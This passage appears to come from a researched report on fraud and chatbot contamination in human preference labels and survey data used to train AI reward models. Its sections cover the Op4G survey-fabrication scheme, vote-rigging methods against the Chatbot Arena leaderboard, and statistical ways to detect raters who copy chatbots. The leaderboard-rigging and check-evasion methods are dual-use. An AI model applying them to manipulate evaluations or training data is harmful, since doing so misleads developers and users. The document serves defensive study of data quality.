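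The scheme began in about 2014, when three of Op4G's leaders agreed to raise revenue by fabricating data. The conspirators recruited employees, relatives and friends, whom they called "ants", to take surveys repeatedly while posing as ordinary participants. Op4G and later Slice paid the ants for each survey and gave each ant an ID number. Spreadsheets had a tab for each ant, with links for entering the same survey multiple times. The ants lived across the United States and in other countries, including Serbia, India and Brazil. Sometimes the conspirators mixed the ants' answers with genuine ones, a practice they called "scrambling the eggs".

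Clients discarded surveys that someone had finished too quickly or submitted repeatedly from one internet address, and they asked screening questions to confirm that respondents belonged to the target group. The conspirators emailed each other instructions for getting past these checks. According to *Third Man Pleads Guilty*, a later release from the same U.S. Attorney's Office, the instructions covered how to answer the screening questions and how long to stay on a survey, and they encouraged ants to use VPNs.

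In March 2020, Stoudt emailed the group about a survey of people with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis who took a particular kind of drug. He listed a payout of $6, estimated that the survey would take two or three minutes, and mentioned twice that it had no open-ended questions. Honest project managers might note this too, but it would help someone faking answers, because the client would have no writing to examine. Preference labels also contain no writing to examine.

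Between 2014 and early 2025, the two firms billed more than $10 million for work that included fabricated data. Such work helped generate about 90% of their revenue over the last six years of that period. The conspirators mixed real and fake answers, so the 90% figure is not the share of answers that were fake. It also can't be applied to the whole survey industry, because it covers only two firms, which the FBI investigated because of the fraud.

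Stoudt and two other defendants, Frank Hayden and Daniel Harriman, had pleaded guilty by early March 2026, and the court scheduled their sentencing for May and June. The local radio station WZID reports in *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* that a fourth defendant, Frank Nappo, has also pleaded guilty, and that investigators have identified at least 64 alleged victims, including Google, Seattle Children's Hospital and several universities. The charges against the other four defendants remain allegations unless they plead guilty or are convicted.

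Even after the scheme came to light, clients couldn't separate the real data from the fake. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had hired Op4G in 2020 for a study of mindfulness. He recounts in Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026) that an FBI agent told him some of the company's data were real, but nobody could know how badly his own were affected. He discarded his data and collected new data, and the main findings held up with slightly different numbers. This supports his conclusions but doesn't show that fabricated data are harmless, because his original sample may have contained little of it. Another team retracted a 2023 study of young adults with cancer, although it couldn't confirm that any of the data were false.

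Kristen Tripphahn exposed the fraud. She joined Op4G as chief operating officer in February 2022 and discovered the scheme about six months later, some eight years after it began. Clients' routine checks had not stopped it, partly because the people selling the data knew the checks and coached the ants to pass them.

Buying from a company with its own panel doesn't rule out fraud. One of the usual arguments for doing so is that the company can watch its members over time, but Op4G had its own panel, and its managers organised the fraud. The ants would also have passed any test that only confirms a person is present, such as reading a number from a moving image. A developer who buys preference labels therefore needs a way to verify raters that doesn't depend entirely on the seller, such as inviting a random sample of them to video interviews.

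No known victim is reported to have bought preference labels from Op4G or Slice. But a labelling firm could organise the same fraud more easily in one respect, because raters choosing between two chatbot answers often don't need to pretend to have a particular disease or job.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Anyone with an interest in the rankings can vote on a public voting site. In 2025, two research teams estimated how many false votes it would take to move a model up or down the rankings on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. They used simulations and past votes, so their results show what an attacker could do but aren't evidence that anyone has done it.

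The site hides the names of the two models until the visitor has voted, so someone who wants to promote one model must first recognise its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that an attacker could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In their offline copy of the site, with no defences against bots, roughly a thousand votes could change the rankings.

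*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes less effort. With more than 190 models on the site, any one of them appeared in only about 1% of new comparisons, so someone who wanted to cast 300 votes for a favourite model would have to open about 30,000 comparisons. But Arena calculates all the scores together, so votes on other models also affect the favourite's rank. If the favourite ranks just below model B, a vote for model C over model B lowers B's score and helps the favourite overtake it. An attacker who voted this way on every comparison could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. The researchers tested this on a record of about 1.7 million real votes, so the false votes would have made up less than 0.1% of the total.

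A small number of false votes can change a model's rank because neighbouring models often have nearly equal scores. Moving a model from the middle of the table to the top would take many more.

Several of Arena's developers worked with Huang, Nasr and colleagues on defences. Arena already used Cloudflare to block bots, limited how fast people could vote and looked for malicious users. It then began adding reCAPTCHA and logins. The researchers concluded that these measures would make an attack substantially more expensive.

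Some of these defences may have weakened since. In Rilla and colleagues' tests, Cloudflare missed every AI agent and reCAPTCHA missed some. Arena may configure both tools differently, so it might block the same agents. Logins and voting limits don't depend on telling a person from a program, but they work only if accounts are hard to obtain in bulk. Email addresses are cheap, and the trade in Outlier accounts shows that people will sell access even to accounts that require identification.

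## What machine-made labels do to a reward model

A false preference label affects a reward model less directly than a false vote affects the tally in a public ranking. The harm depends heavily on whether the false labels are wrong at random or tend to be wrong in the same direction.

### Random errors

Suppose that a share $p$ of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that something reverses each label with probability $e$, whichever answer the rater chose. A label for A can then come from someone who prefers A and whose label stayed as it was, or from someone who prefers B and whose label flipped. The share of labels for A is

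$$q = (1-e)p + e(1-p)$$

If 80% of people prefer A and 10% of labels flip, the buyer sees 74% for A. The Bradley-Terry model converts a preference rate into a gap between two scores by taking $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the learned gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05. A still gets the higher score. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random errors pull every preference towards an even split, but they can't reverse a preference unless more than half of the labels flip. A rater who clicks at random still picks the answer they would have preferred half the time, so a 10% error rate corresponds to 20% of labels coming from careless people or scripted bots that click at random.

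Random errors still increase the number of labels a buyer needs to identify the majority preference with the same confidence. At an error rate of $e$, the buyer needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many, which is 56% more at 10% and about six times as many at 30%. Random errors also shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. If 99% of people prefer A, a 10% error rate cuts the reward gap from 4.60 to 2.11, a loss of more than half, compared with a quarter when 80% prefer A. This could matter for a dangerous answer that nearly everyone rejects, because the reward model would still rank it lower but penalize it less.

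### Errors that lean one way

A chatbot's choices are not random. Where it disagrees with people, it may disagree in the same direction every time. Suppose that raters compare blunt answers with diplomatic ones, and that 45% of people prefer the diplomatic answer while a certain chatbot picks it 80% of the time. If the chatbot supplies a share $c$ of the labels, the share for the diplomatic answer is

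$$q = (1-c)\,p_{\text{human}} + c\,p_{\text{machine}}$$

This passes 50% when $c$ exceeds $(0.50-0.45)/(0.80-0.45)$, or about 14%. Above that share, the reward model learns to favour answers that most people like less.

Collecting more labels doesn't help. When 20% of the labels come from the chatbot, the diplomatic answer gets 52% of the vote. It wins the majority about two times in three in a sample of 101 labels, and almost every time in a sample of 10,001. The larger sample only makes the buyer more confident in the wrong result. If the same 20% had come from random clicking, the diplomatic answer would have got 46% and correctly lost.

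At the 1% rate of ChatGPT help measured on Prolific, the diplomatic answer's share would rise only from 45% to 45.35%. This chatbot could then reverse a majority only where people were split more evenly than 49.7% to 50.3%. That much contamination would have almost no effect if it were spread evenly across a dataset.

The chatbot's labels probably wouldn't be spread evenly across the dataset. On Prolific, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and longer tasks attracted more assistance. Suppose the chatbot made 1% of all labels, all of them on comparisons of long technical answers, which make up 5% of the dataset. It would then have made 20% of the labels on those comparisons, enough to reverse the majority in the example. One rater using the chatbot could have the same effect in a language or specialism that few other raters cover.

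Some machine biases are easier to deal with than others. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a set of course slides by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), lists a preference for the first option among the biases that language models share with people. If the buyer shuffles which answer appears first and the rater pastes both into a chatbot in that order, this bias becomes random error. Shuffling can't remove a bias towards a certain tone or layout, because each answer keeps its tone and layout in either position.

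### How a chatbot's advice changes a rater's choice

Both formulas treat each label as entirely human or entirely machine-made, but a rater may read a chatbot's advice and then decide for themselves. Two experiments measured how people respond to such advice, though neither used preference pairs.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had Prolific workers identify themes in excerpts from recorded community conversations. The preregistered experiment involved 410 people and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main test, five people read each of 200 excerpts from New York and chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. One group worked without suggestions. Three others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as a plain list, a list labelled as coming from AI, or highlighted options on the form.

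When people worked without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of the five chose only 40% of the themes it suggested. When people saw the suggestions, the figure was 81–87%, depending on the presentation, so labelling the suggestions as AI-generated did not stop people from accepting them. The share of suggestions that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted the suggestions. Here too, a buyer could mistake the extra agreement for quality.

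The suggestions could also change a researcher's conclusions. People working alone found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while those who saw GPT-4's plain list found 19.

People took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds when working alone, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may account for some of the difference. They felt more confident with help but failed the questions that checked their understanding about as often as without it. These people had instructions to do the task properly, so a rater who uses a chatbot to get through the work faster may behave quite differently.

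Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade the models. They calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a model finds the correct themes and falls when it adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The score of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way, although neither model had improved. A developer who tests a reward model on labels that raters made with a chatbot's help faces the same problem, because the test would contain the chatbot's errors too.

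Llama's labels scored 0.62 when the researchers used GPT-4's labels as the standard, so the two models agreed more with each other than either did with people working alone. If the same is true of preferences, raters who use different chatbots won't fully cancel out each other's errors.

The experiment shows that people moved towards the model's answers, but not that those answers were wrong. Agreement between people on these themes was low to medium even without help, and GPT-4 may have identified some themes that a tired reader missed.

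In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves, so they knew where every error was. People judged about two thirds of the suggestions correctly.

Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the accounting rules to spot. Choosing between two fluent chatbot answers often involves judgements of this harder kind. Everyone in the study saw suggestions, so the study doesn't show how well people would have done without them.

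Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, probably to avoid the extra work. Beck and colleagues emphasise that this group accepted more wrong figures, but it also rejected fewer correct ones and was slightly more accurate (68% against 66%). A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but the researchers couldn't assign scepticism at random, so something else about these participants may explain the difference. In preference labelling, overruling a chatbot takes no more clicks than following it, but the rater has to read both answers to know when to overrule it.

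Raters can also influence the chatbot. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked language models to choose between two answers, then told them the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider. Across 13 models, the median switching rate was 91%. A chatbot will therefore often agree with a rater who says which answer they favour, and the label will still reflect the rater's preference. The chatbot has much more influence when the rater pastes in both answers without comment.

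### Training on reversed labels

Wu also tested how random errors affect real reward models. Wu made versions of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed at random, and trained two kinds of model on each version. One was DeBERTa, a small text-reading model with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the other was Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion. Wu then tested every model on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels.

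When Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model ranks in the same order as the label, changed much less. It fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and DeBERTa got more than 61% of pairs right with 30% reversed.

Wu presents this as a hidden failure, because a developer who monitors only accuracy would not notice the lost signal. The warning is fair, but the theory also predicts stable accuracy, since random errors shrink the gaps and preserve the order. Gemma lost half of its gap when 33% of labels were reversed, while the theory predicts a loss of about two thirds or more. This may be because the formula assumes a model that fits its labels perfectly, and Wu's models went through the data only once.

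To test whether smaller gaps matter in practice, Wu had a chatbot write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the best. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and at 50% the selected answers were no better than random ones. But the models trained on reversed labels kept giving their own selections higher scores as they had more answers to choose from.

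The result at 50% is unsurprising, because it is equivalent to every rater clicking at random. The highest of 64 scores will also be higher than the highest of two, even if the scores are meaningless. The judge was a reward model trained on the same dataset, so the test measures how far the damaged models drifted from the clean one, which may not match what people would prefer.

The effect depended on which labels were wrong as well as how many. Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, this time choosing either the pairs with the largest score gaps or those with the smallest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal. DeBERTa's choices then differed from those of its clean version on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the clearest pairs and 20% when the reversals were random. This matters for contamination because raters are probably most tempted to consult a chatbot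 about close pairs. But Wu reversed all the close pairs, whereas a chatbot's choice would match the human one on many of them, so the experiment is closer to a worst case.

Wu also cites a 2024 paper by Shen, Sharma and Qin as evidence that reward models withstand random reversals of up to 30–40% of labels. DeBERTa's accuracy with 30% of labels reversed at random is consistent with that. Neither result covers errors biased in one direction. Wu's two models are also tiny by 2026 standards. The larger was more robust, but it also had a different design, so two models are not enough to show that today's larger models would be more robust.

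Serious labelling errors have also gone unnoticed outside such experiments. UltraFeedback is a widely used public dataset in which a language model rated the answers. According to Wu, people discovered a scoring bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the release, and correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### Models that favour their relatives

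Wu's errors were artificial, so they don't show what a reward model or chatbot learns from a particular AI's choices. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) come closer to showing this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a "student" model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against each other. Preference leakage is a judge's tendency to favour a student because the student learned from that judge or a related model.

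The researchers measured leakage by comparing two judges' verdicts. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in only 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that. In this example, Gemini favours its own student by the same amount, so the leakage score, which is the average of the two, is 20%.

The leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair was 23.6% with students built on the small model Mistral-7B and 27.9% with a larger student, Qwen-2.5-14B. But the GPT-4o and Llama pair showed almost no leakage with either student (-0.1% and 1.7%), so leakage depends heavily on which models are involved.

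These students had learned from whole answers, including their tone and layout. A chatbot that only supplies preference labels passes on much less. Li and colleagues also tested this, first training the students on human-written answers and then using DPO to train them on preference labels from GPT-4o or Gemini. The leakage score was 5.2%. All the labels in the second stage came from a chatbot, so a dataset with only a few such labels would probably show far less leakage. Even the 5.2% may be partly chance, because the score was -2.7% when the researchers put examples of a chatbot's answers into the prompt without any training. Differences of a few percentage points therefore don't mean much.

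The researchers also mixed each chatbot's answers with human-written ones, varying the chatbot's share from 10% to 70%. Leakage rose with the chatbot's share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared. But the experiment used machine-written answers, and the rise might be much weaker for machine-made labels.

Style seems to explain part of the favouritism. The judges were roughly no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell three students apart identified the right one 82% of the time. In a later test, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style, and the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on programming and writing.

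A developer can therefore get a misleading result by training on labels that raters secretly took from a chatbot and then using a related chatbot to judge the finished product. Using an unrelated judge helps. When Li and colleagues replaced the original judges with other models from the same series, leakage fell from 23.6% to 8.9%, and with models from older series to 2.8%. But a developer who doesn't know which chatbot the raters used can't be sure which judges are unrelated.

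### When machine labels are useful

Machine labels can also be useful, and developers often use them openly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models from Skywork AI, which let its human raters consult chatbots. The company collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources, many already labelled by AI. People checked a small portion, and language models labelled more, using similar human-checked pairs as a guide. Reward models and further AI checks then filtered the rest. The final training set had 26 million pairs, and on seven standard tests the best resulting model beat every other open reward model the company tried.

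The rules required raters to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. Raters could also ask a chatbot for advice, but they were not allowed to rely on it fully and remained responsible for the final choice.

Liu and colleagues compared three rating methods, starting from a reward model that averaged 71.0 points on the tests. Labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised that average by 0.4 points. Adding AI-written notes on what a good answer should contain brought the gain to 1.1 points, and using the full rules with all the tools brought it to 3.2. Each method used a different batch of pairs, and the batches themselves produced models that differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that.

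This is good evidence that people can label better with tools. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from chatbots, because the full rules also included search engines and code. The tests are also the company's own, and several of them reward factual or mathematical correctness, where such tools help most.

Language models did much worse without human checks. In a separate comparison, using them to filter the pairs added just 0.1 points, and giving them similar human-labelled examples to follow added another 0.9. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the original model. The gain from human checks suggests that a chatbot's judgement is not a full substitute for a person's.

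Skywork AI also had an advantage that someone who buys contaminated labels lacks, because it knew which labels came from machines and kept the human ones separate for testing. With that information, a developer can work backwards from the observed preference rate:

$$p_{\text{human}} = \frac{q - c\,p_{\text{machine}}}{1-c}$$

In the example of the diplomatic answers, a developer who sees a 52% result and knows that 20% of the labels came from the chatbot can calculate the true human rate of 45%. If the developer knows only that the chatbot's share is between 10% and 30%, the human rate could be anywhere from 40% to 49%. If the share could be zero, the human rate could be as high as 52%, so the developer can't tell which answer people preferred.

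Disclosure is useful only if it is accurate. Skywork AI's ban on relying fully on AI may have worked, but in the 2023 summarising experiment on Prolific, directly asking workers not to use AI barely changed the detector's estimate of AI use. A rater who is allowed to ask AI for advice can also follow it every time and look no different from one who considers it first.

The type of task matters just as much. Suppose raters pick the correct solution to a maths problem 70% of the time and a chatbot picks it 90% of the time. If raters secretly use the chatbot for 20% of the labels, the share of correct labels rises from 70% to 74%. The buyer gets a better training set, despite being misled about how the labels were made. The same labels would be less suitable for testing a related model, because any mistakes the two models share would count as correct answers.

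Questions of taste or values often have no correct answer for the chatbot to give. A developer might still decide to train on a chatbot's values, and if it publishes that choice, others can at least judge it. But hidden AI use can ruin a dataset like PRISM, which is meant to record how people around the world differ. Even a chatbot whose choices seemed sensible would replace some of those differences with its own preferences.

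### Human preferences are also unstable

The comparison so far has treated the human preference rate as fixed, but people may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. They compared scores the same person gave to identical or very similar items, and counted a difference of at least 15 points out of 100 as inconsistent. By this standard, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

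One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one rater gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, then gave the lowest rating to a request for nearly the same thing in different words.

Some of this inconsistency may come from the rating format rather than unstable preferences. PRISM raters scored up to four answers side by side, so the same ordinary greeting could score higher or lower depending on the answers beside it. A score out of 100 also leaves more room for variation than a choice between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with harm, politics and other questions of value.

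In Wu's experiment, 50 people on Prolific each compared 20 actual preference pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One participant praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate.

This shows how little people may remember about a choice they have just made, but it doesn't show that the original choice was wrong. Labelling platforms don't normally swap the answers. A more useful result for a buyer is that Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. But if people were split two to one on every pair, two randomly chosen people would also agree about 56% of the time, so the low figure could reflect real disagreement as well as carelessness.

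A small share of machine labels can reverse the majority only on pairs where people are almost evenly divided. People's answers may also be least settled on those pairs, so any single reversal may hardly matter. This instability is a reasonable argument against worrying too much about contamination, but a chatbot could tip thousands of such pairs in the same direction, and a reward model would learn the pattern. People who change their minds at random would tip some pairs one way and some the other.

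Human inconsistency may not be entirely random either. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. People with unsettled views may be more lenient, or careless clicking may have pulled ratings towards the middle of the scale, making very harmful prompts look milder.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating some items and giving less weight to raters who contradict themselves, though they say nobody yet knows whether this improves the reward model. The check could also favour raters who use a chatbot, if the chatbot answers more consistently than people do. Suppose a chatbot makes 10% of the labels, and the check removes 30% of the human labels and none of the chatbot's. The chatbot's share then rises to almost 14%, close to the share at which chatbot labels reversed the majority on diplomatic answers.

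## Estimating contamination when the answer is only a click

Repeating items is one of several quality checks that can favour a rater who copies a chatbot. Text detectors don't work on clicks, so a buyer who wants to know how many labels came from a machine has to look at patterns across many choices, or at what raters did on the page while choosing.

### Why agreement misleads

Buyers of closed-ended labels usually rely on test questions with known answers and on agreement between raters. A capable chatbot passes most test questions. In the theme-labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people who saw GPT-4's suggestions did about as well on the test questions as people who worked alone.

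Agreement with a chatbot can be worse than useless for estimating contamination, as a made-up example shows. A chatbot picks A on half of a set of comparisons. People pick A 80% of the time on those comparisons and 30% of the time on the rest, but they find some comparisons harder than others. Where the chatbot picked A, 90% of people pick A on four-fifths of the comparisons and 40% do on the remaining fifth. Where it picked B, 20% of people pick A on four-fifths of the comparisons and 70% do on the remaining fifth.

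Two honest raters agree on 71% of these items. A rater who copies the chatbot agrees with an honest one on 75%, and two copiers agree on all of them. Copiers agree with honest raters more often than honest raters agree with each other because the chatbot takes the popular side on every clear item, while people sometimes don't. This raises the copiers' agreement by more than the items where the chatbot takes the less popular side lower it. A buyer who selects the raters with the highest agreement will therefore end up with the copiers.

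### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a family of methods for scoring raters when nobody knows the right answers. It was designed to fix an older problem with scoring raters by how often they agree. If 5% of comments are toxic, a rater who answers "not toxic" every time without reading will agree with an accurate rater 95% of the time.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed subtracting the agreement that would have happened anyway. The buyer takes an item that two raters both labelled and gives the first rater a point if their answers match. The buyer then compares the first rater's answer on one item with the second rater's answer on a different item, and takes a point away if those match. Averaged over many items, the score is

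$$S = P(\text{match on the same item}) - P(\text{match on different items})$$

A rater who always answers "not toxic" matches 95% of the time in both cases but scores zero. A rater who clicks at random also scores zero.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to questions with more than two options. It counts two answers as a match if raters give them to the same item more often than chance would predict. On a five-step preference scale, "A is slightly better" and "A is clearly better" would probably count as a match.

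Subtracting chance agreement doesn't catch the copier. In the example, the copier matches an honest peer on 75% of shared items. The copier picks A half the time, so the two raters' answers on different items match half the time, and the copier's score is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. An honest rater scores 0.71 − 0.505, or about 0.21.

This failure is general. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, considered students who grade each other's essays and could save effort by looking only at length or grammar. They proved that if raters can coordinate on an easily checked clue like this, a scoring method that uses only their answers and has no prior knowledge of how honest answers are distributed cannot guarantee that honest work is their best strategy. A chatbot's verdict is another such clue, and a more tempting one because it is often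 a good answer.

### Removing what the chatbot explains

A buyer of preference labels can ask a chatbot to label the same items, and so see the low-effort clue that the essay graders' teacher could not. *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) builds a scoring method on this idea. The preprint, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, contains the full results.

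The buyer groups the items by the chatbot's answer and calculates the peer-prediction score separately within each group. Where the chatbot picked A, the copier always picks A, and an honest peer picks A on 80% of the items. The two therefore agree 80% of the time whether the buyer compares their answers on the same item or on two different ones, so the copier scores 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. Where the chatbot picked B, an honest peer picks B on 70% of the items, so the copier scores 0.70 − 0.70 = 0.

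An honest rater scores 0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08 in the first group and 0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08 in the second. These scores are above zero because people tend to notice the same exceptions, such as an item where the chatbot picked A but B is better. The final score is the average across the groups, weighted by how often the chatbot gave each answer $k$:

$$S = \sum_k P(k)\,\big[P(\text{match on the same item} \mid k) - P(\text{match on different items} \mid k)\big]$$

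The method needs at least two raters per item and many items per rater. It also treats the items as interchangeable draws from one pool and the raters as alike, which is a strong assumption for questions of taste.

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. Under the stronger one, no way of cheating, including forming an opinion and then blending it with the chatbot's, can beat honest work by more than a small margin. This guarantee holds only if the buyer's chatbot labels account for nearly everything a copier's answers share with the truth and with other copiers' answers. The researchers checked this condition on real data and found that it generally failed.

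The weaker guarantee covers raters who answer some items honestly and copy or guess on the rest, provided their own opinion of an item doesn't affect which they do. It requires two honest raters to have more in common, within the chatbot's groups, than an honest rater has with a copier or two copiers have with each other. The requirement for pairs of copiers held in 99 of the 100 combinations of chatbot and labelling task that the researchers tabulated. The exception was GPT-4 on preference labels, which is close to the case that matters most here.

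The researchers call the strategies that the weaker guarantee doesn't cover complex and impractical. But one of them seems quite ordinary. A rater reads both answers, feels unsure and lets a chatbot decide.

### Results on preference labels

One of the two datasets consists of real preference labels. Raters from Prolific compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale, with two ordinary raters and two experts for each pair. The average rater labelled about 180 pairs. In the other dataset, MTurk workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic.

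Nobody knows which of the original raters cheated, so Zhang and colleagues treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied a chatbot on every item, up to 20% guessed at random, and up to 20% gave the dataset's most common answer nine times out of ten. The table shows how well four methods separated the original raters from the cheaters in the preference data. Each figure is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen original rater above a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

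| Chatbot copied | Plain agreement | Ordinary peer prediction | Error-rate model | Conditioned on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The error-rate model, a statistical method from 1979, jointly estimates the right answer to each item and each rater's mistakes. It matched or beat the new method against every chatbot except GPT-4, the strongest of the five. The weaker chatbots' answers probably differed enough from people's for older methods to detect. Against GPT-4, the older methods did much worse, and in the worst tenth of the simulations they tended to rank cheaters above the original raters. The new method scored 0.77 or less in the worst tenth of its simulations.

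A buyer in 2026 has to deal with chatbots far more capable than GPT-4. If these chatbots' choices are also closer to people's, older methods will be even less useful, and the new method will also have less signal to use. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the new method on such models.

The method is cheap to run. The buyer pays for a chatbot to label the items, and labelling half of them was nearly always enough for the method to beat ordinary peer prediction.

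### Four difficult raters

A rater may use a different chatbot from the buyer's. In the worst case, the rater's chatbot disagrees with the buyer's on exactly the items where most people disagree with the buyer's. In the example, someone who copies the rater's chatbot then scores 0.16, twice as much as an honest rater. The real data may not be that extreme, but a second chatbot's answers often had significantly more in common with people's than random guesses did, even within the first chatbot's groups.

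Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score once for each chatbot that raters might be using and keeping the lowest result. This worked well when the cheaters chose between two chatbots and the buyer had labels from both, but it wouldn't necessarily catch someone whose chatbot wasn't on the list. The researchers are less worried about cheaters who each use a different chatbot, because their answers should look like outliers. But in the theme-labelling experiment, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than with people, so answers from different chatbots may be too similar to stand out.

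A rater who copies only some items is harder to catch. In the example, a rater who copies a random half of the items has an expected score of 0.04, halfway between a rater who copies every item and an honest one. With 180 items, chance typically moves a score by about 0.045 in either direction. An honest rater would outscore someone who copies every item about nine times in ten, but would outscore someone who copies half of them only about three times in four. The simulated copiers in the study all copied every item, so the study doesn't show how well the method catches raters who copy only some.

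Large groups of copiers can also distort the score. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and two copiers' answers can have something in common that the buyer's own run doesn't explain. Two GPT-4 copiers scored 0.256 on the preference data, and two people scored 0.225, on the researchers' measure of what two raters have in common within the chatbot's groups. This difference hardly matters while most raters are honest, because the buyer mostly compares copiers with people, but if half of the raters copied GPT-4, the copiers would outscore the honest half.

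Raters can also collude without a chatbot. They could agree to always pick the longer answer, and sorting by the chatbot's choices would only partly remove that pattern. If one person enters the same choices on several accounts and the buyer compares two of those accounts, each scores 0.37 in the example, compared with 0.08 for an honest rater.

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler defence against collusion. Trusted people label a random sample of the items. The buyer pays raters for those items according to how well they agree with the trusted labels, and pays a fixed amount for the rest, so raters gain nothing by colluding. Gao and colleagues prove that this needs fewer trusted labels than combining spot checks with the peer-prediction methods they examined. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the necessary scale. Spot checks alone wouldn't stop copying,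 because the copier in the example would match a trusted person on 75% of items and an honest rater would match on only 71%. Comparing raters with trusted people separately within each of the chatbot's groups would help against both collusion and copying.

An honest rater who happens to agree with the chatbot on every item also scores zero. No calculation based on the choices alone can distinguish this person from a copier, because their answers are identical. Honest raters with unusual tastes can also look like cheaters. Someone who likes short answers when most people like long ones may even have a negative score. Some of the original raters in the preference data scored below the average cheater. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these raters had difficult items or were themselves cheating, but unusual taste could also explain their scores. The risk of mistaking honest raters for cheaters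 is greatest in a dataset of varied opinions like PRISM.

### Records of what the rater did

A labelling website can also record how raters behave. Much of the evidence about these records comes from surveys with written answers, and some of the most useful clues are missing when the answer is only a click.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per comparison | Choices made too fast to have read both answers | Someone who waits for a chatbot, which looks like careful reading | Low |
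| Copying | A rater who copies the answers being compared | Screenshots, some browser extensions, photographs | Low if the site stores only the length; higher if it stores the text |
| Pasting | Very little, because a click-only task has nowhere to paste | Nearly all chatbot use | Can capture private text |
| Leaving the page | Visits to another tab or window | A chatbot built into the browser, a second device | Moderate, though it needn't record where the rater went |
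| Mouse activity | Some automated programs | Anyone who clicks on a chatbot's advice | Moderate |
| Screen recording | A chatbot used on that screen | A second device | High, because it can capture messages and other private windows |

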